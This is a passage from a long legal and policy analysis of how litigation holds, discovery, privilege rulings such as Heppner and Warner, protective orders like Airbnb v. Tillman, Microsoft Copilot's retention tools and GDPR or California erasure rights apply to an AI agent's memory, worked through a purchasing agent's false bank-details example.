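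In the example, the agent acted on 3 March, but the company had no reason to take a snapshot until 2 April. The payment depended on a selection from M(3 March), while the snapshot contains M(2 April). If the software rewrites the store every night, about 30 rewrites separate the two. Merging two entries into one discards information, so nobody can reconstruct the earlier store from the later one alone. A complete event log or version history could supply the missing information. The company would also need the retrieval log to show which entries the agent received.

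Rule 37(e) does not penalise the company for changes the software made in March, before the duty began, although record-keeping laws might. But the company must preserve any relevant old versions, logs and backups that still exist on 2 April, and should start with those due to expire soonest. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them, which probably explains why an order issued in mid-May preserved some data from April.

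Wang worried that users might be more likely to delete the chats that mattered to the case. The latest-value rule builds a similar bias into snapshots of agent memory, because a later snapshot will lack the entries that newer ones contradicted. Those entries may be the most important evidence in a dispute over which account number or payment term applied at the time.

If the agent still deals with the supplier, the company also needs to capture later changes. Weekly snapshots could miss an entry that the agent writes and merges into another on the same day. Saving a version at every change avoids this. If the relationship is over and the agent no longer writes anything relevant, one snapshot with the surviving logs and versions is probably enough.

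Keeping every version of a few hundred short notes about one supplier costs little, so the company would struggle to argue that doing so would be disproportionate. The argument is stronger if thousands of customers share the store, because each version would then contain personal data about people unconnected with the lawsuit. The company could limit the hold to entries about the supplier, but a search for the supplier's name would miss a derived note that says only "payment details updated". Provenance links, which connect a derived note to its sources, would let the company find such notes. Without them, the safer choice is to copy the whole store and restrict who can read it.

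The company can also propose a narrower hold to the supplier's lawyers, much as the publishers and OpenAI agreed on a list of domains. An engineer should first check what the company's software can search and separate. If the company tells the court that a targeted hold is impossible, and it later emerges that it had the tools for one, the supplier could use that statement as evidence of intent.

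## Who can obtain an agent's memory, and what is privileged?

The purchasing company may have a duty to preserve its agent's entire memory while the lawsuit lasts, but the supplier's lawyers may be entitled to only part of it. They have to ask whoever holds the memory, and the company can withhold anything privileged, which means the law protects it from disclosure.

### Asking the company

In a US civil case, the supplier would start with Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34, which lets one party request documents and electronically stored information in another party's "possession, custody, or control". Control matters most for agent memory because a vendor often stores it.

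Most federal courts find that a party controls something if it has a legal right to obtain it on demand. Some, including trial courts in New York, also count the practical ability to obtain it as control. A party can therefore control some parts of the purchasing agent's memory but not others.

| Where the memory is | Does the purchasing company control it? |
|---|---|
| Files on the company's own servers | Yes, it already possesses them |
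| A hosted store that the company can read and export | Yes, under either test |
| Old versions that the vendor keeps for a limited time | Yes, while the company can still retrieve them |
| The vendor's backups and internal logs | Probably only if the contract gives the company a right to them, or the vendor supplies them when customers ask |

In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court in Michigan found that the city controlled old text messages held by an outside messaging company, because the city could consent to their release. By the same reasoning, a company that buys an agent can't refuse a request for the agent's memory merely because it is stored on Anthropic's or AWS's servers. A contract that lets the company export all of that memory will help it investigate its own agent, but will also widen what its opponents can demand.

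### Asking the provider

The supplier could instead subpoena the AI provider, which is not a party to the lawsuit. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, would probably prevent the provider from handing over the agent's memory. The Act generally forbids companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of what customers store with them. It allows disclosure if the customer consents, but it has no exception for civil subpoenas. A subpoena can still produce other account records, such as login dates.

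How well the Act fits AI services is unsettled. It protects stored data when the provider holds the data solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to access it for other purposes. A business account whose contract forbids the provider to train on customer data fits that description fairly well, but a consumer account whose terms allow training fits it less well. An opponent could therefore argue that the Act does not protect the consumer account's contents.

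The Act is also much less of an obstacle when the provider is the defendant. The publishers suing OpenAI obtained millions of chats from users not involved in the case through ordinary discovery, because OpenAI was a party and held the logs.

### Warrants, consent and reports to the police

Prosecutors generally need a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of an account, but they often do not need to go to the provider. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, quote Michael Price, an official at a defence lawyers' association, as saying that most people simply let the police look through their phones. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri suspected of damaging 17 parked cars, let officers look through his in 2025. They found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded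 guilty.

A provider can also go to the police on its own initiative under the Stored Communications Act if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to murder his ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty to charges including stalking.

Waldvogel and De Vynck's review, published by the Washington Post in August 2026, found only 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Police and civil parties must have obtained logs in more cases than that, since they don't have to present everything they collect. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

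The examples in the review all involve chat logs, and neither they nor the rulings discussed below depended on saved memory. This is unsurprising, because most of these cases concerned what a person had said or intended, and a chat contains the person's own words. In one of the civil cases, an employer suing a former tire salesman found a chat in which he asked whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. A saved memory saying "user is interested in email recovery" would have been much weaker evidence. Because courts have barely seen saved memory, they have to apply rules developed for chats and ordinary documents to it.

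### Heppner's defence notes

*United States v. Heppner* tested both attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. He had lawyers, but without asking them he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents with a warrant then searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged, partly because he had made them in order to talk to his lawyers, with whom he had since shared them.

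In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated attorney-client privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any, but decided that he had not. Sending the exchanges to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

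The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them. They conceded that the reports affected their strategy but did not reflect it. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent if the lawyers had told Heppner to use it. Courts have long extended privilege to some accountants on that basis.

A rule of criminal procedure exempts defendants from producing, in pretrial discovery, documents they made during the defence of the case. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant. Heppner was convicted at trial in May of securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

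### Why other courts protected AI-assisted work

On the same day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in a civil case. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti (2026) denied the company's motion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The motion was late, which was enough to deny it, but Patti also held that the work product doctrine protected the material and that Warner had not waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and that a person waives the protection by disclosing the work to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

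Rakoff and Patti both treated the chatbot as something other than a human adviser, but with opposite effects, mainly because they applied different doctrines. Attorney-client privilege requires a lawyer, so a tool cannot create it, and disclosure to almost any outsider can destroy it. Work-product protection requires only a lawsuit and someone preparing for it, and typing notes into a tool does not show them to the other side.

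The remaining difference between *Warner* and *Heppner* is over work product. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado followed *Warner* and distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. First, civil cases have their own rule, Rule 26(b)(3), which protects material prepared "by or for" a party and does not require a lawyer's involvement. Second, someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate, whereas Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers. The judge also disagreed that storage by a third party ends confidentiality, suggesting that otherwise everyone with a Gmail account would have given up their privacy.

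Neither distinction settles whether protection applies when a company has lawyers but an employee consults an AI tool about a civil lawsuit without telling them. The text of Rule 26(b)(3) favours protection. But Rakoff expressly disagreed with an earlier civil decision that protected work a party did without a lawyer's direction, so he might well rule against the company. It is safer for the lawyer to direct the work in writing. A business contract with strong confidentiality terms also helps, though Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) noted in March that no court had tested this. Such a contract would answer Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but the tool would still not be a lawyer.

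Most of an agent's memory will qualify for neither protection, since it exists to get routine work done. When the purchasing agent recorded the false bank details on 3 March, nobody expected a lawsuit, so the company would have to produce that entry if the supplier asked for it. If the company's lawyer has the agent prepare a report in April on what went wrong, the report is probably work product. The court in Patti made the same distinction for documents written by people. It protected two internal investigation reports because Gilbarco's staff wrote them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business.

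Even then, the facts in the report are not privileged, so the supplier can still ask witnesses about them. Under Rule 26(b)(3), a court can order a party to produce work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. If the company has let its software overwrite the original entry and the lawyer's report contains the only surviving quotation from it, the supplier has a good argument for seeing that passage.

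### When one summary mixes legal advice with business

Suppose the agent can read the company's email. On 6 April the company's lawyer advises settling if the supplier will accept less than €40,000. That night the memory software merges the advice with older entries into one summary: "Supplier's bank details changed 3 March. Payment went to wrong account. Settle below €40,000."

The supplier is entitled to the first two sentences but not the third. The company can black out the third and list it in a privilege log, as it would with an ordinary document. But models often blend their sources more thoroughly than this. A note that says "supplier's claim looks weak" might come from the lawyer's email or from the agent's own reading of the invoices. The party claiming protection has to prove it, and the company may be unable to do so without a record of where the note came from.

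The company may also have lost the privilege when the software made the copy. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had typed their confidential information into Claude. Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. An opponent could make the same argument about advice that an agent copies into memory on a consumer service. The company would reply that it did not choose to disclose the advice, although someone did connect the agent to the lawyer's email deliberately.

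Shared memory creates a similar problem inside the company. Businesses keep legal advice privileged partly by limiting it to people who need it, but a shared store may return it to any employee who asks a related question. The agent might even include the €40,000 figure in a reply to the supplier, which would disclose it directly to the adversary and endanger both kinds of protection. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) can preserve protection for privileged material that a party discloses by accident in a federal proceeding, if the party took reasonable precautions and acted promptly to correct the mistake. The rule probably would not cover an email that an agent sends in the course of business.

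A company can avoid most of this by keeping legal matters in a separate store that its purchasing agent cannot read. Sorting the material afterwards is much harder, since a lawyer would have to check every derived copy.

### Airbnb v. Tillman: access counts as submission

The access that lets an agent collect a company's own legal advice can also expose an opponent's confidential material, which parties often receive in discovery under a protective order. On 2 December 2026 a federal court in Kansas decided how one such order applied to an agent that could read files on a user's computer.

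Alan Tillman is defending himself without a lawyer in a trademark lawsuit brought by Airbnb. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, traces the dispute over AI use in the case to a model clause that the court had added to its standard protective order. The clause required anyone submitting confidential information to an AI tool to "ensure" that they could delete it when the case ended, that unauthorised people could not see it, and that the environment was secure. Airbnb and Tillman agreed on a stricter version, which the court entered in March. It required anyone who "intends to submit" such material to certify each safeguard in writing first.

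The material Airbnb then gave Tillman included confidential marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report. In April it reminded him by email of the steps he had to take before "uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. At his deposition in July, he said that ChatGPT had helped him write nearly all his documents for the lawsuit, but that he had uploaded nothing, because Airbnb's files were on his own hard drive. He also acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

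In August, Tillman described the setup in more detail. He kept all the case files in a folder on his computer, which a desktop project in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had permission to read when it worked on the case. The project ran through a ChatGPT account at the Business level or above. Tillman said he could erase the folder and the outputs saved on his machine, but he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems".

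Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected the distinction between uploading a file and giving an agent access to it. At a conference in September, she said that she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving an agent access to the documents was not submitting them. Tillman proposed rewriting the clause to cover an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a file, even a local one. In her December order, Wieland called the change unnecessary and pointed out that his wording would still cover what he had done.

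She permanently barred Tillman from using AI to access or review Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files to where his tools can't access them, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had prepared with it. His deadlines run from 9 to 31 December, and either side can still object to the district judge.

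The ruling makes technical sense. When an agent relies on a model in the cloud, the application has to send the model any text it reads, even if the original file stays where it is. The decision is less clear about an agent that has permission to open a folder but never opens it, because Tillman conceded that his agent had reviewed the expert report. Moving the files away does not remove anything the agent has already copied from them into its memory.

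Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Capconvert v. Brown*, in which a California court temporarily barred a former employee and his new company from using his old employer's information. In July, a magistrate judge found that they had violated the order by continuing to run AI agents that they had developed with that information or that still had access to it.

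### Conditions on AI tools

Tillman's difficulty in certifying deletion is likely to recur, because courts increasingly ask for it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the original protective order in another Kansas case, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, required the parties to delete all confidential information from AI tools, including anything used for training, when the case ended.

In *Morgan v. V2X*, Dominguez Braswell barred the parties from entering confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider agrees by contract not to store or use inputs for training, or to disclose them to third parties except where the service depends on it. The contract must also let the user delete the material on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. The plaintiff had to name any AI tool he had already used with confidential material, because he had not shown how a product's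 name could reveal his strategy.

These conditions are easier to meet than the Kansas certification because a user can read a contract but cannot inspect a provider's backups. They also prove less, since a contractual right to deletion does not show that the provider has deleted every copy. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her order would rule out most free and cheap AI tools for confidential material and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

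### Should there be an AI privilege?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the order to preserve ChatGPT logs by proposing an "AI privilege", under which talking to an AI would be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor (VentureBeat, 2025). In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman argues that society protects conversations with lawyers and doctors because they are so personal, and that people now confide in AI in a similar way.

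In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins (2025) considers what he regards as the best arguments for such a privilege, namely that it would encourage candour, protect personal autonomy and promote responsible use of AI. He rejects it as legally unsound and undesirable policy, and at the least premature under present conditions. Rakoff quoted Robbins's point that existing privileges rest on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer owes duties to the client and can face professional discipline for breaking them, but no comparable system applies to a chatbot.

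The argument that a privilege would encourage candour is weaker than it looks, because people such as Schaefer and the tire salesman already confide in ChatGPT without one. It will become stronger if reports of such cases make people more guarded. Fairness is a better reason for some protection. A person who cannot afford a lawyer or therapist may ask a chatbot the same questions without the confidentiality that a richer person gets. But in lawsuits, courts can partly address this through the work product doctrine, as Patti and Dominguez Braswell did, without creating a new privilege.

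The proposal concerns people seeking advice, and extending it to agents would be much harder to justify. The purchasing agent's note about bank details is part of how the company paid the wrong account, and nobody shared it in confidence to get help. A privilege that covered such notes would let a business withhold the explanation for a decision simply because it had delegated the decision to software.

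## Can current products hold, search and delete memory?

A company can meet these duties only if its software can find an agent's memory, keep it unchanged and delete it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, is a useful test because Microsoft publishes detailed instructions for the people who manage Copilot's data. They work mainly in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, which includes eDiscovery, a search tool for legal cases.

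Copilot remembers three kinds of information: custom instructions about how a user likes to work, saved memories that the user asks it to keep, and details it infers from past chats. According to Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over*, the third kind arrived in March 2026, eight months after the other two.

Suppose Paolo, who handles invoices at the purchasing company, uses Copilot. In March he asks it to remember the supplier's new account number, which is the false one. Copilot also infers from his chats that he deals with Ms Rossi.

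### Copilot's memory in May 2026

According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators in May 2026, all three kinds were stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, described each memory as a contact entry, as in an address book. Microsoft's tools treated these entries very differently from chats.

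| Item (May 2026) | Could administrators search it? | Did retention policies and legal holds apply? | Who or what could remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Yes | Yes | The user or a deletion policy, but a hold kept a copy |
| Saved memories | Yes | No | The user or an administrator |
| Details inferred from chats | Yes | No | Copilot, the user or an administrator |
| Custom instructions | No, but the user could export them | No | The user |

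For a lawyer, the most serious problem was the lack of a legal hold for Copilot's memory. A hold on Paolo's mailbox on 2 April would have protected his emails and chats, but he could still have deleted the false account number from Copilot's memory, and Purview would not have kept a copy. The company would have had to export the memory immediately, and again whenever it might have changed.

A lawyer who used only Purview's "Copilot activity" filter could also have missed Paolo's saved memories and wrongly told the supplier that he had none. That filter finds chats, not memories. To find memories, the lawyer would have to search for contacts, which also brings up every ordinary contact in the mailbox, and then pick out the entries in the CopilotMemory folder.

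Turning memory off to stop anything from changing would have made things worse, because Copilot deletes the details it inferred from chats 30 days after memory is turned off. It keeps only saved memories and custom instructions. An administrator who turned memory off on 2 April would have lost the inferred details in early May, and a court might not accept turning it off as a reasonable step under Rule 37(e). In the blog post, davidrobbins doesn't mention this deletion and writes that memory items remain until a user or administrator removes them. That is true of saved memories but not of inferred details, which Copilot can also update or discard by itself.

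Privacy officers had better tools, because administrators could search, export and delete saved and inferred memories when someone asked about their personal data. They still had to look in more than one place, since deleting a chat did not delete the saved memories that came from it. Copilot did remove an inferred detail within seven days once the user had deleted every chat that mentioned it. But if the company's own schedule deleted the chats, for example after three months, the memories stayed.

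Storing memories by mailbox also makes a request from Paolo much easier to answer than one from Ms Rossi, because his memories are all in one place. Her name could be in the memories stored for any employee who has dealt with the supplier, and searching contacts for it would also find her ordinary contact card. For custom instructions, the company would have to ask each employee for an export.

An auditor had the least evidence to work with, because memory actions left no entries in Purview's audit log. The log records who used Copilot and when, and eDiscovery supplies the text of the chat. If Copilot gave Paolo the false account number while he was preparing a payment, the auditor could read that answer and might find the number in Paolo's Copilot memory. But the log would not show when the number was saved or changed, or whether Copilot had used that entry in its answer.

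### How Purview keeps a chat

For comparison, Purview stores a copy of each chat prompt and response in a hidden mailbox folder, according to Microsoft's documentation on retention for AI apps. If a company keeps chats for 30 days and a user deletes one on day 10, eDiscovery can still find the copy until the 30 days are up. Purview then deletes it permanently, usually within about a week, unless a legal hold or another retention policy suspends the deletion.

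Paolo therefore can't tell from his screen whether a chat still exists. Deletion can also take much longer than the policy suggests. In Microsoft's example, a chat under a one-day deletion policy can take 16 days to disappear from searches.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended chat retention to all supported Copilot apps, acknowledging that its policies had not consistently covered them before. The update did not cover memory.

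### Did Microsoft close the gap?

In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature on its product roadmap that would keep earlier versions of Copilot memories, with general release planned for September. The feature seems to have arrived slightly late. Asböck (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory*, reported on 4 October that it was available and showed its settings page, while Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, expected it in late October. A staged release would explain the difference. A company can check its own Purview settings to see whether it has the option.

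When a user edits or deletes a memory, Purview can now keep the earlier version for a period the company chooses. It stores that version in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where authorised staff can search for it. With this feature in April, Paolo could have corrected the account number in Copilot while the company kept the false one as evidence.

The feature does not do everything a legal hold does. Neither Asböck nor Microsoft's roadmap entry mentions holds, so Microsoft's statement in May that holds do not apply may still be correct. A long retention period would be a reasonable substitute if it outlasts the lawsuit. The company also has to set the policy before the memory changes, because Purview can't recover wording that nobody kept.

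It is less clear whether Purview keeps the old version when Copilot changes a memory by itself. Asböck describes versions that Purview keeps when a user updates or deletes an item. The roadmap entry refers more broadly to historical versions of "inactive memory items", including details inferred from chats. This matters to lawyers because people are unlikely to notice Copilot's own revisions. A company could test this by letting Copilot revise an inferred detail and then searching for the old version.

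The feature helps the privacy officer less than it helps the lawyer. It leaves live memories under the control of Copilot and its users, so the company still can't make them expire after, say, a year. It also creates another copy that the officer has to find. If Paolo deletes a memory about Ms Rossi, he will no longer see it, but the old version may still be in a folder he can't open.

Redmond reports that, in a second change that autumn, Microsoft is removing Copilot chats from older retention policies that covered both Copilot and Teams. A company that relies on such a policy has to create a new one for Copilot, or it may stop retaining the chats just as it starts retaining the memories.

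Microsoft's documentation changes often too. Microsoft (2025) issued a notice about chat-history memory in September 2025. An outside archive records nine updates to the notice, but Microsoft displays only the latest version. A company that may have to explain to a court what its software could do on a past date should save a dated copy of the instructions it followed.

### Emails and meetings now feed memory

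Copilot's memory also began to draw on much more material in October 2026. According to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026), a feature called Work Insights learns from users' Teams chats, Outlook emails and transcripts, and from other systems their company has connected. It is on by default for users with a premium licence. Copilot can now learn about Ms Rossi from the emails she sends Paolo, whereas before it would have remembered her mainly because of something he typed into a chat.

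Copilot already had a feature that Microsoft called communication memory. It uses AI to summarise what each user can access, such as transcripts of meetings they attended (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Explains the Differences Between Copilot Memories*, 2025). If five people attend a meeting about the missing payment, Copilot may form five separate memories of it. Lawyers would then have to compare several machine-written accounts with the transcript, if the company still has it.

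The company has little control over what Copilot learns. Administrators can turn personalisation off for everyone or for a chosen group, but Topedia Blog found that they can't turn off Work Insights separately. If a user asks Copilot to forget a detail, Microsoft promises that Copilot won't use it to personalise future responses, which is weaker than a promise to delete it. Copilot can also still access the underlying emails when personalisation is off. When Topedia Blog turned it off and asked Copilot what it knew about the user from work content, Copilot did not use its saved memory but still answered from work data.

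The roadmap entry for the retention feature mentions saved memories and details inferred from chats. It predates Work Insights, so a company should also test whether Purview keeps old versions of details that came from emails. In November Microsoft announced that Copilot would learn users' preferences across Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs, so an old memory could affect someone's work in more places.

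Deleting a source file may not remove information from it that is stored in an AI agent's memory. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026) describes Priority Cleanup, a preview feature that can permanently delete files, including old Teams recordings and transcripts. It can override a legal hold after a simulation and approval from a second administrator. A company that deletes a transcript this way should still check whether Copilot's memory contains anything from it.

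### ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and AWS

Other products give companies different kinds of history. The Copilot entry below describes the product as of October 2026. The other entries rely on undated documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, so customers should check them against their current settings.

| Product | What it stores as memory | A source of history for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Entries in each user's mailbox | Earlier versions, if the company has set a retention policy |
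| ChatGPT | Saved memories and a memory summary, alongside chats and files | Copies of chats, if the company captures them |
| Claude's memory tool for developers | Files on storage the customer controls | Whatever the customer's own software records |
| Anthropic's hosted agent memory | Text documents on Anthropic's platform | A version at every change, kept for a limited time, and a log of reads and writes |
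| AWS AgentCore | Raw events and the facts, preferences and summaries extracted from them | The raw events, unless the developer chose not to store them |

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Copilot does not delete any saved memory that came from it. A company can use Purview to retain copies of employees' prompts and responses in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini if it has set up a policy to capture them. According to "Information security and compliance," Purview's search and retention tools also covered Claude's Enterprise plan by October 2026, but its tools for preventing leaks of confidential data did not. A copy of a chat does not necessarily include the memory the provider made from it. Before relying on any of these tools for a legal hold, a company should save a test memory and check whether a search finds it.

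The difference between business and consumer accounts matters most when employees use personal accounts at work. Purview's list of supported apps includes consumer ChatGPT as well as ChatGPT Enterprise, so the company may have a copy of what Paolo typed into his personal account at work. But the company has no administrator's access to that account's memory and probably doesn't control the memory under US discovery rules, so the supplier might have to ask Paolo for it.

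Anthropic's hosted store comes closest to providing what the auditor lacked in Copilot. Its event stream could show that the purchasing agent read the note with the false bank details just before it paid the invoice, and its saved versions could show the note's contents at that moment. With Claude's memory tool, the company can keep everything as long as it likes, but only if its developers have built the version history, search and holds themselves.

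Many developers will not have built in ways to hold, search and delete memory, and the software they build on may not help. Ding and colleagues propose testing how memory systems handle changes and recover from bad entries, as well as whether they answer questions correctly. Their pilot found that current memory wrappers, the software layers that connect a model to its memory store, do not expose some of the information such a test needs. A company choosing a product can run a simpler test by saving a false account number, correcting it, deleting it, and then asking its lawyer, privacy officer and auditor what they can still find.

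## What does the right to erasure require?

When someone asks a company to delete what its agent remembers about them, the company has to work out which entries are personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ms Rossi's name and work email address qualify, even though she appears in the purchasing agent's memory only because of her job. An entry can also qualify without naming her, such as a note that "the supplier's invoice contact prefers phone calls" if she is the only person who handles the supplier's invoices.

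The agent's guesses about a person are also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because opinions about a person relate to that person. If the agent notes that Ms Rossi is careless with paperwork, the note is her personal data even if it is wrong and no employee has read it. The GDPR applies wherever she lives because the purchasing company is established in the EU.

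### Who has to answer the request?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance that Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published in February 2026, a company that hands work to an agent remains the controller, and a provider that supplies the agent as a service is generally the company's processor. Ms Rossi can therefore send her request to the purchasing company, which must get its vendors to delete their copies.

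The AEPD warns that a provider may also use the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model. The provider would normally be a controller for that use and need its own legal basis.

Paolo's employer is responsible for what he asks Copilot to remember for his job, because he is not a controller when he uses it for work. The GDPR exempts people who use an assistant for purely personal or household purposes, but not the company that provides the assistant. Responsibility is least clear if Paolo types Ms Rossi's details into a personal account at work. His employer may be at fault for letting him handle her data that way, but would have to ask him to delete it.

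### When a company must erase

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) lists the six grounds for erasure in Article 17:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
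- The person successfully objects, or objects to direct marketing.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the company to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The first and third grounds will probably matter most for an agent at work. Companies often cite their "legitimate interests" to justify keeping notes about business contacts. A contact can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

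The company has one month to respond. It can take two more if the request is complex or it has received many, but it must tell the person so within the first month. If it refuses, it must explain why and mention the right to complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Article 19 also requires the company to tell everyone it gave the data to that the data has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, if the agent emailed its note about Ms Rossi to the company's accountants, the company must tell them. A log of what the agent sent makes these recipients much easier to find.

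Article 17 has five exceptions. The two most relevant to agent memory cover data the company needs to comply with a legal obligation and data it needs for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The others protect free expression, public health, and archiving or research.

Companies often apply the exceptions too broadly. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions, including organisations that applied them automatically without considering each request. One organisation applied its longest retention period to all its data. The exceptions cover only what is necessary, so a company that must keep an invoice for tax purposes can't use that duty to justify keeping its agent's opinion of the sender. A company with thousands of machine-written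 notes may still be tempted to keep them all by calling them business records.

### Wrong memories and old ones

Some duties apply even if nobody makes a request. Under Article 5, a company must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and must not store it in identifiable form for longer than the company needs it. Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed.

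Whether an entry is accurate depends on its purpose, as the Court of Justice held in *Nowak*. The agent uses live memory to make its next decision, so the company has to correct a false statement about Ms Rossi there. A preserved copy shows what information the agent had on a certain day, and for that purpose the false statement is an accurate record, provided the company labels it as false.

The AEPD asks companies to consider whether an agent needs personal data about past customers to serve future ones. It recommends separate deletion deadlines for different kinds of data, and separate memories for different purposes, cases or users. It also suggests letting users turn persistent memory off, and points out that this is different from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored, which does not erase anything.

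Activity logs need the same attention because they can hold personal data about employees, customers and people who should never have been in the system. The AEPD calls them "shadow memory" for this reason. If one model serves several purposes, its logs collect personal data from all of them. The AEPD advises companies to log little more than each request's origin and type in the model component, and to log the content separately for each purpose. It expects companies to choose and configure memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights from the start. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so companies there would need a good reason to depart from it. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that the UK's data protection authority had already published a similar analysis.

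Half of the authorities in the EDPB's investigation also raised concerns about back-ups. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may sometimes be unwise because its integrity matters after an attack. In that case, the company should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Otherwise, restoring the agent's memory after a crash would also restore the notes about Ms Rossi.

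### California's narrower right

EFF, a digital rights group, counted nineteen US states that protect a right to delete personal data. California's law applies to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal information, and since 2023 it has fully covered employees and business contacts. An amendment in force since 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. A business has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend the deadline once by another 45 days.

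California's right to delete is narrower than the EU's because it covers only information that the business collected *from* the consumer. An agent's own conclusion about Ms Rossi arguably falls outside it, as does an email about her from a colleague. She could still ask the business to show her the conclusion or correct it. The state's attorney general decided in 2022 that the right to know covers inferences a business generates internally if it uses them to profile someone. Under California's Delete Act, data brokers must also delete many of their inferences.

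A legal hold causes far fewer problems under California law, because the statute expressly preserves a business's ability to comply with federal law and to exercise or defend legal claims. Regulations also let the business leave data in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

### Does a US legal hold override a European request?

The GDPR's legal-obligation exception lets a company keep data under a hold only if "Union or Member State law" requires it. A US judge's order doesn't qualify, and neither do Rule 37(e) or the SEC's record-keeping rules. A European company therefore can't refuse Ms Rossi's request just because US law requires it to keep the data.

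The legal-claims exception fits better. It has no geographical limit, and the GDPR's transfer rules contain a similar provision that the EDPB accepts for US litigation. The exception arguably also covers evidence that hurts the company, which a hold requires it to keep even though this seems unnecessary for its defence. The exception does not specify whose claim the data must serve, and destroying unfavourable evidence would damage the company's defence because a US court might presume the worst about what was missing.

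The exception covers only data necessary for the legal claim, a stricter limit than US preservation duties, which can extend to anything likely to matter. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a dispute over hours worked on a building site, the Court of Justice told national courts to weigh the interests of the people named in a document before ordering a party to produce it, and to consider protections such as replacing names with codes. The ruling concerned EU courts, but a company that keeps data for a US lawsuit would be wise to make the same assessment.

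#### Restriction as a middle course

Article 18 of the GDPR allows a person to have their data restricted. The company can still store the data but can otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. An agent that retrieves a restricted note to choose a supplier would break this rule.

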